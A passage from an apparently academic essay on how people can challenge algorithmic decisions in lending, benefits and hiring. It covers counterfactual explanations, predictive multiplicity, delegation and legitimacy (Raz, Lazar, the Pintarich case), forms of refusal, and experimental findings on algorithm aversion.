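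Freiesleben and colleagues then show how little a counterfactual proves. They trained a program on a public set of 1,000 German credit records. It refused one applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, so the program was probably wrong about one of these two requests. The applicant still doesn't know which, and perhaps the lender should have refused both. The researchers had deliberately let the program fit its data too closely. It was right only 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A careful lender's program should make fewer such errors.

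They prove similar limits for two other popular methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME estimates which entries pushed the score up or down for people similar to the applicant. Anchors finds a few entries that were enough to produce the result. When the output of either method goes against common sense, it shows at most that the program makes a mistake in some case similar to the applicant's, which is true of most programs.

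### What a challenger needs

Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people better evidence, starting with predictive multiplicity, which occurs when several equally accurate programs disagree about the same person. Training a program involves arbitrary choices, including the random numbers that start the process, and other choices would have produced a slightly different program. Suppose Osei's lender trains ten equally accurate programs, and four would approve him while six would refuse. Either the four or the six are wrong, depending on whether his data justify approval, so a program picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about him. More generally, the chance of error is at least the share of programs in the smaller group, provided that the data are correct and the lender has no good reason to prefer one of the programs.

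The authors count such disagreement among the grounds for reversing a decision. It seems a better reason to review the decision than to approve the loan, since six of the ten programs would still refuse Osei and the disagreement does not show which are right. Other applicants would also learn from the programs' results that their cases were clear, and someone refused by all ten would know to look for a different argument.

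Applicants should also see the data the lender used and be able to run the program on a limited number of alternative inputs. Osei could then prove that he owes $4,000, enter that figure and show the lender a score of 56. To keep refusing him, the lender would have to reject its own program's result. Stewart proposes a similar right to test a system with changed inputs, which people could use before going to court.

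Finally, people should be able to add facts that the program didn't use. A student whose work is flagged as cheating by software can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Reyes's doctor's letter is evidence of this kind. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that decisions made with more evidence are on average at least as accurate as those made with less, but only on the assumption that the decision-maker weighs the evidence perfectly. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, most bail judges did worse than the algorithm even though they had information it lacked. A right to submit evidence therefore requires reviewers who can use that evidence well.

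The authors judge institutions by the institutions' own aims, and argue that European data protection law already gives people some claim to this evidence. This helps Osei, because he and the lender both want a loan that he will repay. It helps Reyes less, because part of her complaint is that her agency chose the wrong thing to predict.

### How strong a case must be

Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence a person needs to start a review (the triggering standard) from the evidence needed to reverse the decision (the overturn standard). They adopt the triggering standard, so a person need only show a serious possibility of error. A reviewer with access to the whole file can then check whether there was one. The German applicant's odd result could reasonably start a review under this standard, although it falls well short of proving that the refusal was wrong.

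Sometimes a counterfactual alone gives a person strong grounds for complaint. If an employer's program would have given an applicant an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has such grounds even if a smaller change would also have got him the interview.

In other cases, people need more to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, whose case Vredenburgh discusses, has bipolar disorder, and employers rejected him for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. He would have to show that a better test result would have got him an interview, that his illness explained the result, and that it did not affect his work. Reports from his earlier jobs could show that his work was unaffected, but another applicant with the same score might have no such reports. Huang and Grote also imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's program rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue,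 because vegans often lack iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. Even if the program is right about 95% of patients, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5%, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why.

No standard letter could anticipate all these arguments. Someone also has to test combinations of characteristics, because a program might treat white women and black men fairly but not black women. The number of possible tests grows quickly, and ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,023 combinations of changes to try. Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own questions, up to a limit, with help from a case worker who knows the program and the relevant law.

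### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Lenders may worry that people who know how a score works will manipulate it. Huang and Grote accept this, and add that privileged people are better placed to do so. The risk applies mostly to future applications. When Osei disputes his refusal, he asks the lender to use the debts he really had, which he can't change afterwards. Advice about future applications is harmless if following it makes someone a safer borrower, as paying off debt usually does. Manipulation is a serious problem when a score relies on something superficial, such as the make of an applicant's phone, but a refusal on that basis would be hard to justify to the applicant anyway.

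Companies also want to protect trade secrets. People can test a program without seeing its code, but enough tests would reveal how it works. If the lender reported exact scores, Osei could work out all three weights in its formula by raising one entry at a time. A real program with hundreds of entries would take many more tests, so limiting the number of tests can protect it. The limit would also protect people whose records the lender used for training, since the program's answers can leak information about them. But it would leave some mistakes undiscovered, so the number of tests allowed should depend on how much the person has to lose. Freiesleben and colleagues add that if a company can't give people what they need to challenge a decision, perhaps it should not automate that decision.

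Case workers, extra models and replies to new evidence all cost money. Huang and Grote discuss critics who object that nobody demands so much of human institutions. Some of these critics would have independent experts certify programs, as regulators approve medicines, instead of explaining each decision to a layperson. Certification would probably catch a badly inaccurate program more cheaply than thousands of complaints would. But experts could have certified Reyes's program as accurate overall without noticing that the form had no question about bad days. Even after regulators approve a medicine, they collect reports from patients who react badly to it. Huang and Grote do not settle how much cost is acceptable. Citron's argument at least shows that courts should count the benefit of a correction to everyone it would help, not just to the person who complained.

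### Reasons that are not the real ones

An explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong. LIME replaces the program with a simpler formula that may fit it badly, and a language model can write a persuasive reason that had no effect on its decision. Companies can also mislead people with true statements. A lender that doubted its record of Osei's debts could choose to tell him only about his income. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this practice explanation hacking.

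If Osei picks the tests himself, the lender can't keep him from testing the weak point, and he sees what the program does instead of relying on someone's account of it. A language model might give different answers to the same file, so a tester would have to run each version several times. If an official makes the final decision, testing the program will not show how the official used its output. Huang and Grote leave such cases aside, although many agencies work this way.

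### People who cannot fight

This is a lot to expect of someone who has just lost her income. Reyes would have to understand the letter, think of the right questions and act within thirty days, possibly during a week when she can't hold a pen. Behm knew about his illness but may not have realised that it had anything to do with a personality test. Huq's worry that who appeals may depend on money and education applies here too.

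Rubel and colleagues reply to a related objection, that most people will never use the information. They point out that few patients refuse treatment, yet doctors must still tell all of them what it involves. This is a good reason to inform people, but it doesn't help a claimant who has the information but can't act on it. The case workers that Huang and Grote propose would help her more, provided the agency offers one to everyone it refuses, without waiting to be asked.

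Institutions could also look for mistakes themselves, without waiting for the people affected to complain. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) describes software that rescores every candidate as if they belonged to the advantaged group and flags the decisions that change. Barach tried it on public data sets, including census records that stood in for job applications. Reviewers who checked 5% of the decisions would have found 55% of the candidates who lost out because of characteristics such as sex, race or age, compared with 6% if they had chosen whom to check by group membership.

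But Barach's software can test only the characteristics that someone has given it, so it would miss Reyes's bad days, which a case worker could ask her about.

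## Delegation, authority and when people may refuse

A case worker who asked Anna Reyes about her bad days might get the decision against her reversed. Reyes could still object that the legislature gave officials the power to decide and never allowed them to hand the decision to a program. Delegation means giving another person or a machine a decision that one has the authority to make. Her objection is about who may decide, so it would stand even if the program were accurate and the agency explained every refusal.

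Being good at a decision does not give anyone the right to make it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of a careful investor with an impulsive friend. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but may not take it over without permission. They don't think every automated decision needs new permission, since a lender, for instance, may already have the legal power to set its loan terms. Permission becomes an issue when automation brings in a new decision-maker or changes what an existing one can do. For example, Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk score, gained influence over which defendants American courts detained, a power that had belonged to the state.

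### Raz's service conception

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Joseph Raz was a legal philosopher, and his answer, the service conception, is that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* sets out its three parts:

- Normal justification: someone has authority over a person who would act better on the reasons that apply to her by following the authority's directives than by judging for herself.
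- Dependence: the authority bases its directives on those same reasons.
- Pre-emption: the directive replaces the person's own judgement about what to do, instead of being one more thing to weigh.

A patient who wants to get well does better to take the dose her doctor prescribes than to adjust it by guesswork, but she still watches for signs that the doctor is careless or dishonest.

An accurate bail score could have this kind of authority over a judge. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied assessed the same risks less accurately than the algorithm. On Raz's account, those judges should have followed it, and the few who did better should have kept using their own judgment.

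The account does much less to justify the decision about Reyes. Her score contains no instruction for her to follow, so it cannot help her act on her own reasons. At most, it could guide an official who had to decide her claim. That official's reasons concern whether she can work, but the 0.38 estimates what earlier officials did, so the score fails the dependence condition.

Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly, as it plausibly does in choosing whom to marry. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), he limited the account to cases where people can still evaluate the authority's performance, which is easier for a judge using bail scores than for a benefits official.

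### Lazar on legitimacy and the duty to explain

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) asks what power is for, how its holders use it and who has the right to hold it. He thinks competence settles only one of these three questions. People have a reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, because they never authorised him. Where power is used to govern and much is at stake, Lazar thinks the right to hold it must come from democratic authorisation.

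Lazar then argues that authority depends on people being able to recognise it. Suppose a town has a computer choose 100 litter wardens in secret and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a stranger orders someone to pick up a wrapper and cannot prove that he is a warden. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the stranger any authority, although it meant to.

Those who govern with software must therefore be able to explain what they do. Lazar thinks they owe this duty mainly to the whole political community, whereas Vredenburgh's right to an explanation belongs to the person decided about. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out which rules and data the agency used, who chose them and who authorised those people, but the agency need not explain every refusal separately. Lazar accepts that someone whom an unauthorised system rightly refused may have no complaint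 of her own, but her fellow citizens have one because someone is governing them without their permission.

One objection is that patients prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that trials can test the drug, that patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. He says bail decisions cannot be tested in this way because nobody can find out what a detained defendant would have done. He overstates this, since Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges without needing to know that about any particular defendant. His point about shared interests is stronger. An agency saves money whenever it refuses a claim, so a claimant has less reason to trust a program she cannot examine than a patient has to trust a drug.

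*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues, against a related view, that opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate only by leading to violations of people's rights and of duties owed to them. It adds that algorithms do not seem to have such duties. Even if algorithms have no such duties, the officials who use them do.

Private firms find it harder to show authorisation. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Such a body can make the company apply its rules more fairly, but it cannot explain why a company should set the rules of public debate. Abiri is concerned with whether people accept power as rightful, which is different from whether it is rightful. As Stone and Mittelstadt point out, the public thought well of Enron until its fraud came out.

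### Powers that officials must use themselves

Under the non-delegation doctrine, a person given a power by statute may not pass it on unless the statute allows it. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the English Court of Appeal held that a port manager's suspension of London dockers had no effect because the law gave the power to suspend to a local board. Courts don't apply the doctrine rigidly. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the same court accepted that civil servants may act in a minister's name, since no minister could take thousands of decisions personally. But those civil servants answer to the minister, and it is uncertain whether a program can act in the minister's name too.

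A related doctrine forbids officials to fetter their discretion, which means committing in advance to a policy so firmly that they stop considering individual cases. In the 1960s the British government gave firms grants for new equipment, but not for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, challenged the policy and lost in the House of Lords. Lord Reid held that a ministry may adopt a policy as precise as a rule if the ministry is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

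A program that refuses every hardship payment below some score would fail Lord Reid's test unless an official was willing to hear from the people it refused. An official who merely signs what the program proposes may also fail the test. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, warn that discretion can become illusory when the official who gives final approval cannot realistically repeat the search that produced the output. They want legislation to specify in some detail what a system may do.

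On Raz's account, an official should let an accurate score replace his own judgement, but the fettering doctrine forbids this. A legislature can settle the conflict by deciding that accuracy matters more for some kinds of decision and allowing software to make them. Australia did this for business names in 2011, when a statute treated a computer program's decisions as the agency's own.

### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

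In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) describes how an officer spoke to both men and then typed some details into a computer template. The resulting letter stated that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest. The officer sent it without reading it. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required ATO speaks on correspondence error*, the system did not let the officer change the wording or the interest calculation.

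Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then said it had never decided to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of it. Pintarich argued that the letter was itself the decision and that the office could not make a second one.

Two of the three appeal judges ruled against Pintarich. They agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. But they held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had concluded only that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay. The officer had not considered the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair.

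Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the court should ask whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would regard the letter as a decision. If the officer had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's mistake, the office could not have disowned it. Kerr added that the majority's idea of a decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

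The rule that a decision needs a human mind cost the taxpayer in this case about $300,000, although it may sound like protection against machines. Under the same rule, Reyes's overnight refusal would not count as a decision on her claim. She could then demand that someone decide it, but she might be unable to use a right of appeal that exists only against decisions. The majority said their general test might not fit every issue, and they were not ruling on a fully automated system. Kerr's approach does not ensure that anyone has thought about the case, but it is fairer to people who receive such letters, because they can read the letter and cannot know what an official was thinking.

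### Handing over one's own choices

People also delegate decisions about their own lives. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that anyone who accepts another's authority gives up autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that people also surrender some judgement when they make promises and contracts, and that handing over some decisions can free them to think about more important ones.

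Suppose Ben Osei, the invented loan applicant, uses an AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf. He tells it to compare lenders and fill in applications for up to $10,000, and he decides whether to sign. Osei exercises his autonomy by using the agent, because he sets its aim, can check its work and can stop it at any time. His choice doesn't give anyone permission to automate decisions about other people. It also differs from ticking a box that lets a lender's program evaluate him, because that program acts for the lender.

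Consent has to be informed and voluntary, and Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it usually is when an institution imposes the system. People often don't know that a program is judging them. They may also have no real alternative, because there is only one provider, as in a criminal court, because every provider uses similar software, or because the nearest alternative is too far away. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify systems where little is at stake, because only then can people reasonably choose to go without them. Pressure also undermines consent to an agent. If Osei's employer requires him to let an agent manage his calendar and messages, his agreement is mainly evidence that he wants to keep his job.

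Dependence is harder to detect because it develops after a free choice. If Osei relies on the agent for ten years, he may no longer know what a fair interest rate is, and so be unable to tell if the agent began to favour lenders that paid its maker. Bhorat cites the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who thought people had lost, in turn, the knowledge of how to make things, how to live and how to theorise, though Bhorat suspects that Stiegler exaggerated. Good results would not fully remove the concern. Lazar describes someone who lets an astrologer make every decision and happens to prosper. She directs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

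### Forms of refusal

Someone who appeals accepts that the agency may decide her claim but argues that it decided wrongly. Opting out means asking for a different decision-maker, with permission from the institution or a statute. It follows from the idea of consent, since agreement means little from people who could not have said no. In "Informed Refusal" (2016), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin criticises medical ethics for attending to consent and neglecting refusal. Resistance in the strict sense means refusing, without permission, to comply or cooperate, so it includes neither appeals nor opt-outs.

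**Non-cooperation** is the simplest kind. Reyes could leave the online form blank and post her doctor's letter instead. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used the term conscientious refusal for disobeying a legal order on moral grounds without trying to win over the public. Such refusal is fairly easy to justify when the person who refuses bears the consequences. But Reyes would lose her benefit without hurting the agency. Non-cooperation gives people leverage only over an institution that needs their data, work or custom. Technology can also remove the chance to disobey, as in Tasioulas's example of systems that disable a driver's car after a missed payment.

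**Deceiving the system** is harder to justify. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's *Obfuscation* (2015) defends feeding misleading data to those who collect it, mainly for people who can neither see nor refuse what a stronger party does with their data. One example is a browser extension that hides a user's real searches among random ones. Reyes might tick the box for people who can hardly walk, which is true of her three days a week. That could get her the benefit she is probably owed, and the form gave her no honest way to claim it. But she would risk a fraud charge, and her false entry would go into the records analysts use to score later claimants. She also has little excuse for lying while she can still send the letter to an official.

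**Collective protest** mostly needs no special defence because it is usually legal, as when British students marched against their computer-adjusted exam grades in 2020. Under Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience, protesters who break the law must act publicly and without violence, against a clear and serious injustice, after ordinary appeals have failed. On Lazar's argument, citizens whom the system never judged may also complain, because unauthorised power wrongs them too. Raz argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that people in a liberal state have no right to civil disobedience, because they can take part in politics lawfully, though he thought particular acts might still be justified. His argument is weaker when people are protesting against a company whose customers and workers have no vote on its rules.

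Officials can put pressure on an agency by withdrawing their work, as strikers do, but claimants cannot. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) bases resistance to rule by algorithm partly on the political thought of the Reformation. Writers in that tradition, such as Johannes Althusius, generally gave the right to resist a tyrant to lesser officials and not to private individuals. On that model, the civil servant asked to sign the refusals is the person best placed to resist the agency's software.

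### The Shipt workers

Shipt, an American delivery company owned by Target, used to pay its workers $5 an order plus 7.5% of the bill. In 2020 it introduced an algorithm that set pay by estimated effort and did not publish the formula. Workers compared notes online and suspected a pay cut. One of them, Willy Solis, organised a campaign with the researcher Dana Calacci, who describes it in "The Gig Workers Who Fought an Algorithm" (2024). Calacci built a tool that read screenshots of pay receipts, which workers sent by text message. More than 200 workers took part, and about 40% of them were earning at least 10% less than under the old formula.

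Workers who had lost money were probably more likely to send receipts, so the share of all Shipt workers who had lost money may have been lower. But the company had the complete figures and could have published them. Organisers also called a walk-off in July 2020. They had a good case for it, because Shipt had changed workers' pay without giving them a vote, a clear explanation or a way to check the result, and the main harm to anyone else was a late grocery order. The campaign attracted press coverage, but Shipt kept the algorithm.

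### Free-riding, queues and unequal exits

People who refuse can take advantage of people who don't. If most claimants let the software decide, officials have time to give the few who opt out a careful reading that the agency could not give everyone. Many philosophers think that those who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe it their share. A. John Simmons limits this duty with the example of an institute that benefits philosophers and then demands dues from people who never joined. Reyes did not join a scheme for faster decisions either. The objection is stronger against someone who opts out merely because a human might be more lenient.

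Harm to other people is a more serious problem. Suppose the agency's officials can read 20,000 files a year and already receive that many. If another 5,000 claimants opt out, after a year 5,000 files will be waiting, which is three months' work. Claimants whose cases had to go to an official will wait longer for money they need. The agency could hire more staff or give urgent cases priority, but without extra staff, a right to opt out shifts the delay to other claimants. Refusal at work can have similar effects. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were turning off their Uber and Lyft apps together just before flights landed. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares, so passengers paid more because of the drivers' dispute with the companies.

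Finally, well-off people can refuse more easily. A rich borrower can find a bank where a manager still reads applications, and a parent with a car can reach a school that does not use an algorithm for admissions. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that poor and marginalised people have fewer such alternatives, so a system that relies on consent for its legitimacy will be least legitimate for them. The economist Albert Hirschman described a further danger in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a public service such as a school declines, the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they are also those who would have complained most effectively. If educated claimants all asked for an official instead, the agency might never hear what was wrong with its form.

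## Experiments on what people object to

Some claimants who ask for an official instead of software may object to any automated decision about them. Others may expect mistakes, decisions that don't take account of what they said, or refusals without a reason. An agency could address the second group's objections by improving its process, but only an official could satisfy the first group. Psychologists have tried to find out how common each objection is.

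### What people want from a procedure

Much of this research starts from the study of procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is reached rather than of its result. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared ways of running a trial. People thought a trial fairer when the parties controlled the presentation of evidence, even if they lost. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people who can't make the decision themselves want at least to influence it.

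The psychologist Tom Tyler added that people treat a procedure as a sign of their standing in the community. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to regard those institutions as legitimate, whether or not they had got what they wanted.

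Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated the two explanations in a 1990 experiment with 179 undergraduates, who had to meet a target on a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

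A program that uses what people say should satisfy them if they mainly want influence, but if they want recognition from someone who represents their community, talking to a program may seem pointless however well it uses what they say.

### Trust after a mistake

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs at least as well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced it to how people react to errors. In the first of five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory predicted how well real business students had done. Beforehand, some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

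Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model and $1.38 by using their own predictions. Yet those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen neither the model nor themselves perform, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not clearly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

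Three further experiments, with 354, 410 and 1,036 people, gave similar results. The published statistics imply that the correlation between seeing the model perform and betting on the human was 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.12 to 0.23 in the others. In one experiment the human was a stranger, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it, then measured how far they moved:

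weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight, received the same advice and could then change their guess. Half were told the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm and 30% when they were told it came from other people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations (*d* = 0.42). The researchers found the same preference when 215 people forecast the popularity of songs, and when 286 people guessed whether one stranger would find another attractive (*d* = 0.44). They also asked 119 academics to predict the result about attraction, and on average the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

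The two sets of findings are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, Dietvorst's participants chose the model more often than the human when they had not seen either perform. People seem to start with some faith in algorithms and lose it quickly when they see a mistake. The human advice in Logg's experiments came from ordinary participants, so those experiments do not show that people would prefer an algorithm to a doctor or a trained official.

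In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will also use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. But the participants in all these experiments were choosing which prediction to use, as an official would, and were not the subjects of the decision. The results help explain why judges and managers override scores, but they are weaker evidence of what Anna Reyes would object to. She would see only the program's mistaken decision about her, and none of the decisions it got right.

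### The fear of being treated as average

People have a more specific complaint when they imagine a machine assessing them. In "Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence", Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered more than 200 business students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would assess them and about 27% when a computer would, although the researchers described both as equally accurate.

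The researchers attribute the difference to what they call uniqueness neglect, the belief that a machine will miss what is unusual about a patient. People who considered themselves more unusual were more resistant. The resistance disappeared when they described the machine's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the machine only supported a doctor's decision.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of the experiments, in which people rated their preference between two providers from 1 to 7. When the machine was much more accurate than the doctor, average ratings were between 5.5 and 6.0, clearly in favour of the machine. Accuracy affected the ratings two to three times as much as whether the provider was human. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is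 an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. In their view, people dislike a provider being AI but weigh that against cost and performance, so better performance can outweigh the dislike.

Employees make a similar complaint. In "When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair" (2020), David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon ran four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in a real organisation. Participants thought a personnel decision was less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person made the same decision. They assumed the algorithm had left out qualities that are hard to measure, and so had less accurate information.

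Reuben Binns and colleagues studied how people judge explanations of automated decisions in a 2018 paper, whose title quotes a participant's objection to "reducing a human being to a percentage". They interviewed 19 people in a laboratory and tested two larger groups online, using imagined decisions such as a refused loan or a higher insurance premium. Participants saw up to four kinds of explanation: how much each fact counted, what change would have reversed the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people in the same categories. When 325 people each saw only one kind, the kind they saw made little difference to how just the decision seemed. When 65 people saw all four, they liked the similar past case least. Some participants in the laboratory found generalisations about them undignified, while others thought that a machine's decision at least involved no personal ill will.

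These beliefs would be correct in Reyes's case, though psychologists often present them as obstacles to useful technology. Her form had no question about bad days, and the program did not use her doctor's letter. Much of the resistance in these experiments is therefore about what information the machine uses, and its designers can change that.

### A hearing before a machine

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether a better procedure would make an AI judge acceptable. The researchers gave 1,710 Americans a story about John Smith, who loses a dispute over a $2,500 camera, is refused bail, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. They randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.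 In a second experiment, 5,086 people read only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Change to the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Judging by the published standard errors, the preference for a human was about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second. The preference was no larger for a prison sentence than for a camera. A hearing helped the algorithm about as much as the human judge, which is surprising if people think that only a human can listen to them.

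In the second experiment, people saw an algorithm that offered a hearing and clear reasoning as about as fair as a human who offered neither. When the human offered both as well, people still preferred the human. An agency could use this result to defend replacing officials who never meet claimants or explain their decisions, but not officials who do.

Chen and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the decision-maker. Lower expectations of the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in fairness, even though the story had told everyone that the decision-maker, whether human or algorithm, was highly accurate. Doubts about the algorithm's thoroughness accounted for 27%, doubts about whether it understood John's perspective for 12%, and doubts about whether John would feel he had a chance to speak for only 2%. If these figures can be added, about 30% of the gap remains,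 and some of that may be an objection to the machine itself. The percentages are uncertain, though, because someone who dislikes machines may give them low marks on every question.

Newer experiments with language models suggest that people's objections depend on what they want from a hearing. In "Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy" (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people, who described emotional experiences and received replies written by a language model. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when told that a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Here people did object to the source, since the same kind of model wrote the replies either way.

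Job applicants reacted differently in an experiment that the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel describe in "Voice AI in Firms" (2025). A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and 78% of those given a choice chose the AI. The AI interviews drew out more job-relevant information and led to 12% more job offers.

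A person in distress may want someone to care, whereas an applicant mainly wants a chance to provide useful information. Reyes might want both, but if she had to choose, she would presumably prefer an AI interviewer that asked about her bad days to an official who did not. The Philippine experiment supports using a machine to interview applicants, but it does not show that they would have accepted a machine's decision to reject them.

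### Moral decisions

In "People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions" (2018), psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People preferred humans to make them, even when the machine's decision turned out well. This preference was related to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. The aversion weakened when the machine only gave advice or was described as more expert, but it was hard to remove.

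This is among the best evidence for an objection to the machine itself, though that objection may depend on what people think machines are like. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion, Gray and others, Americans compared moral advice from the language model GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times*, and rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. The participants were rating advice, not accepting a ruling about themselves. But people who find a machine's moral reasoning sound have less reason to assume that it cannot think about right and wrong.

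### When people prefer the machine

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants, including most of the older experiments described above. It found that people preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when AI seemed more capable than humans at the task and the task did not seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50).

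In one of the supplementary analyses in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, people preferred humans for tasks where AI seemed capable but they wanted personal treatment (*d* = −0.36). People would therefore probably resist even a very capable program deciding disability claims, which plainly need personal treatment. The preference for humans was strongest (*d* = −0.70) where AI seemed incapable and personal treatment was unnecessary, so people do not want a bad machine even for routine work. Whether a task was logical or emotional did not reliably predict when they would prefer AI.

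Independent coders, not the participants, rated each task's need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains that a recruiter may find sorting applications impersonal while an applicant finds it very personal. An agency that classified benefit claims as routine administration could likewise overlook how personal they are to claimants. The studies also differed a great deal. Even for tasks that met both conditions, the supplement's estimates imply that some new studies would find a preference for humans.

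Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a smaller average preference for humans, *d* = −0.21. The effects shrank as the studies became more realistic. *AI aversion or appreciation?* likewise found that people's preference for AI was weaker in their actions than in their statements. Preferences for humans and for AI may therefore both look stronger in questionnaires than they are in practice.

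Opinion polls seldom mention any drawback to human decisions, but some experiments do. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), by the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch, found that people often chose an algorithm when it cost them less or offered them more, and that costs and benefits influenced them more than accuracy did. People also tended to stay with whichever decision-maker was the default. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people divided about equally between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many became more favourable to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their preference.

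The people whose views did not change may be the ones who object to machines as such. An average would hide them, because it can be the same whether everyone mildly prefers humans or a minority strongly does. A right to opt out would serve such a minority without imposing human officials on everyone else.

### From imagined cases to real ones

Most of these participants read about an imagined decision and lost nothing if it went badly. They also read quickly, and in the larger experiment by Chen and colleagues, about a fifth could not correctly recall whether John had a hearing. These errors probably made the measured effect of a hearing smaller than the real one.

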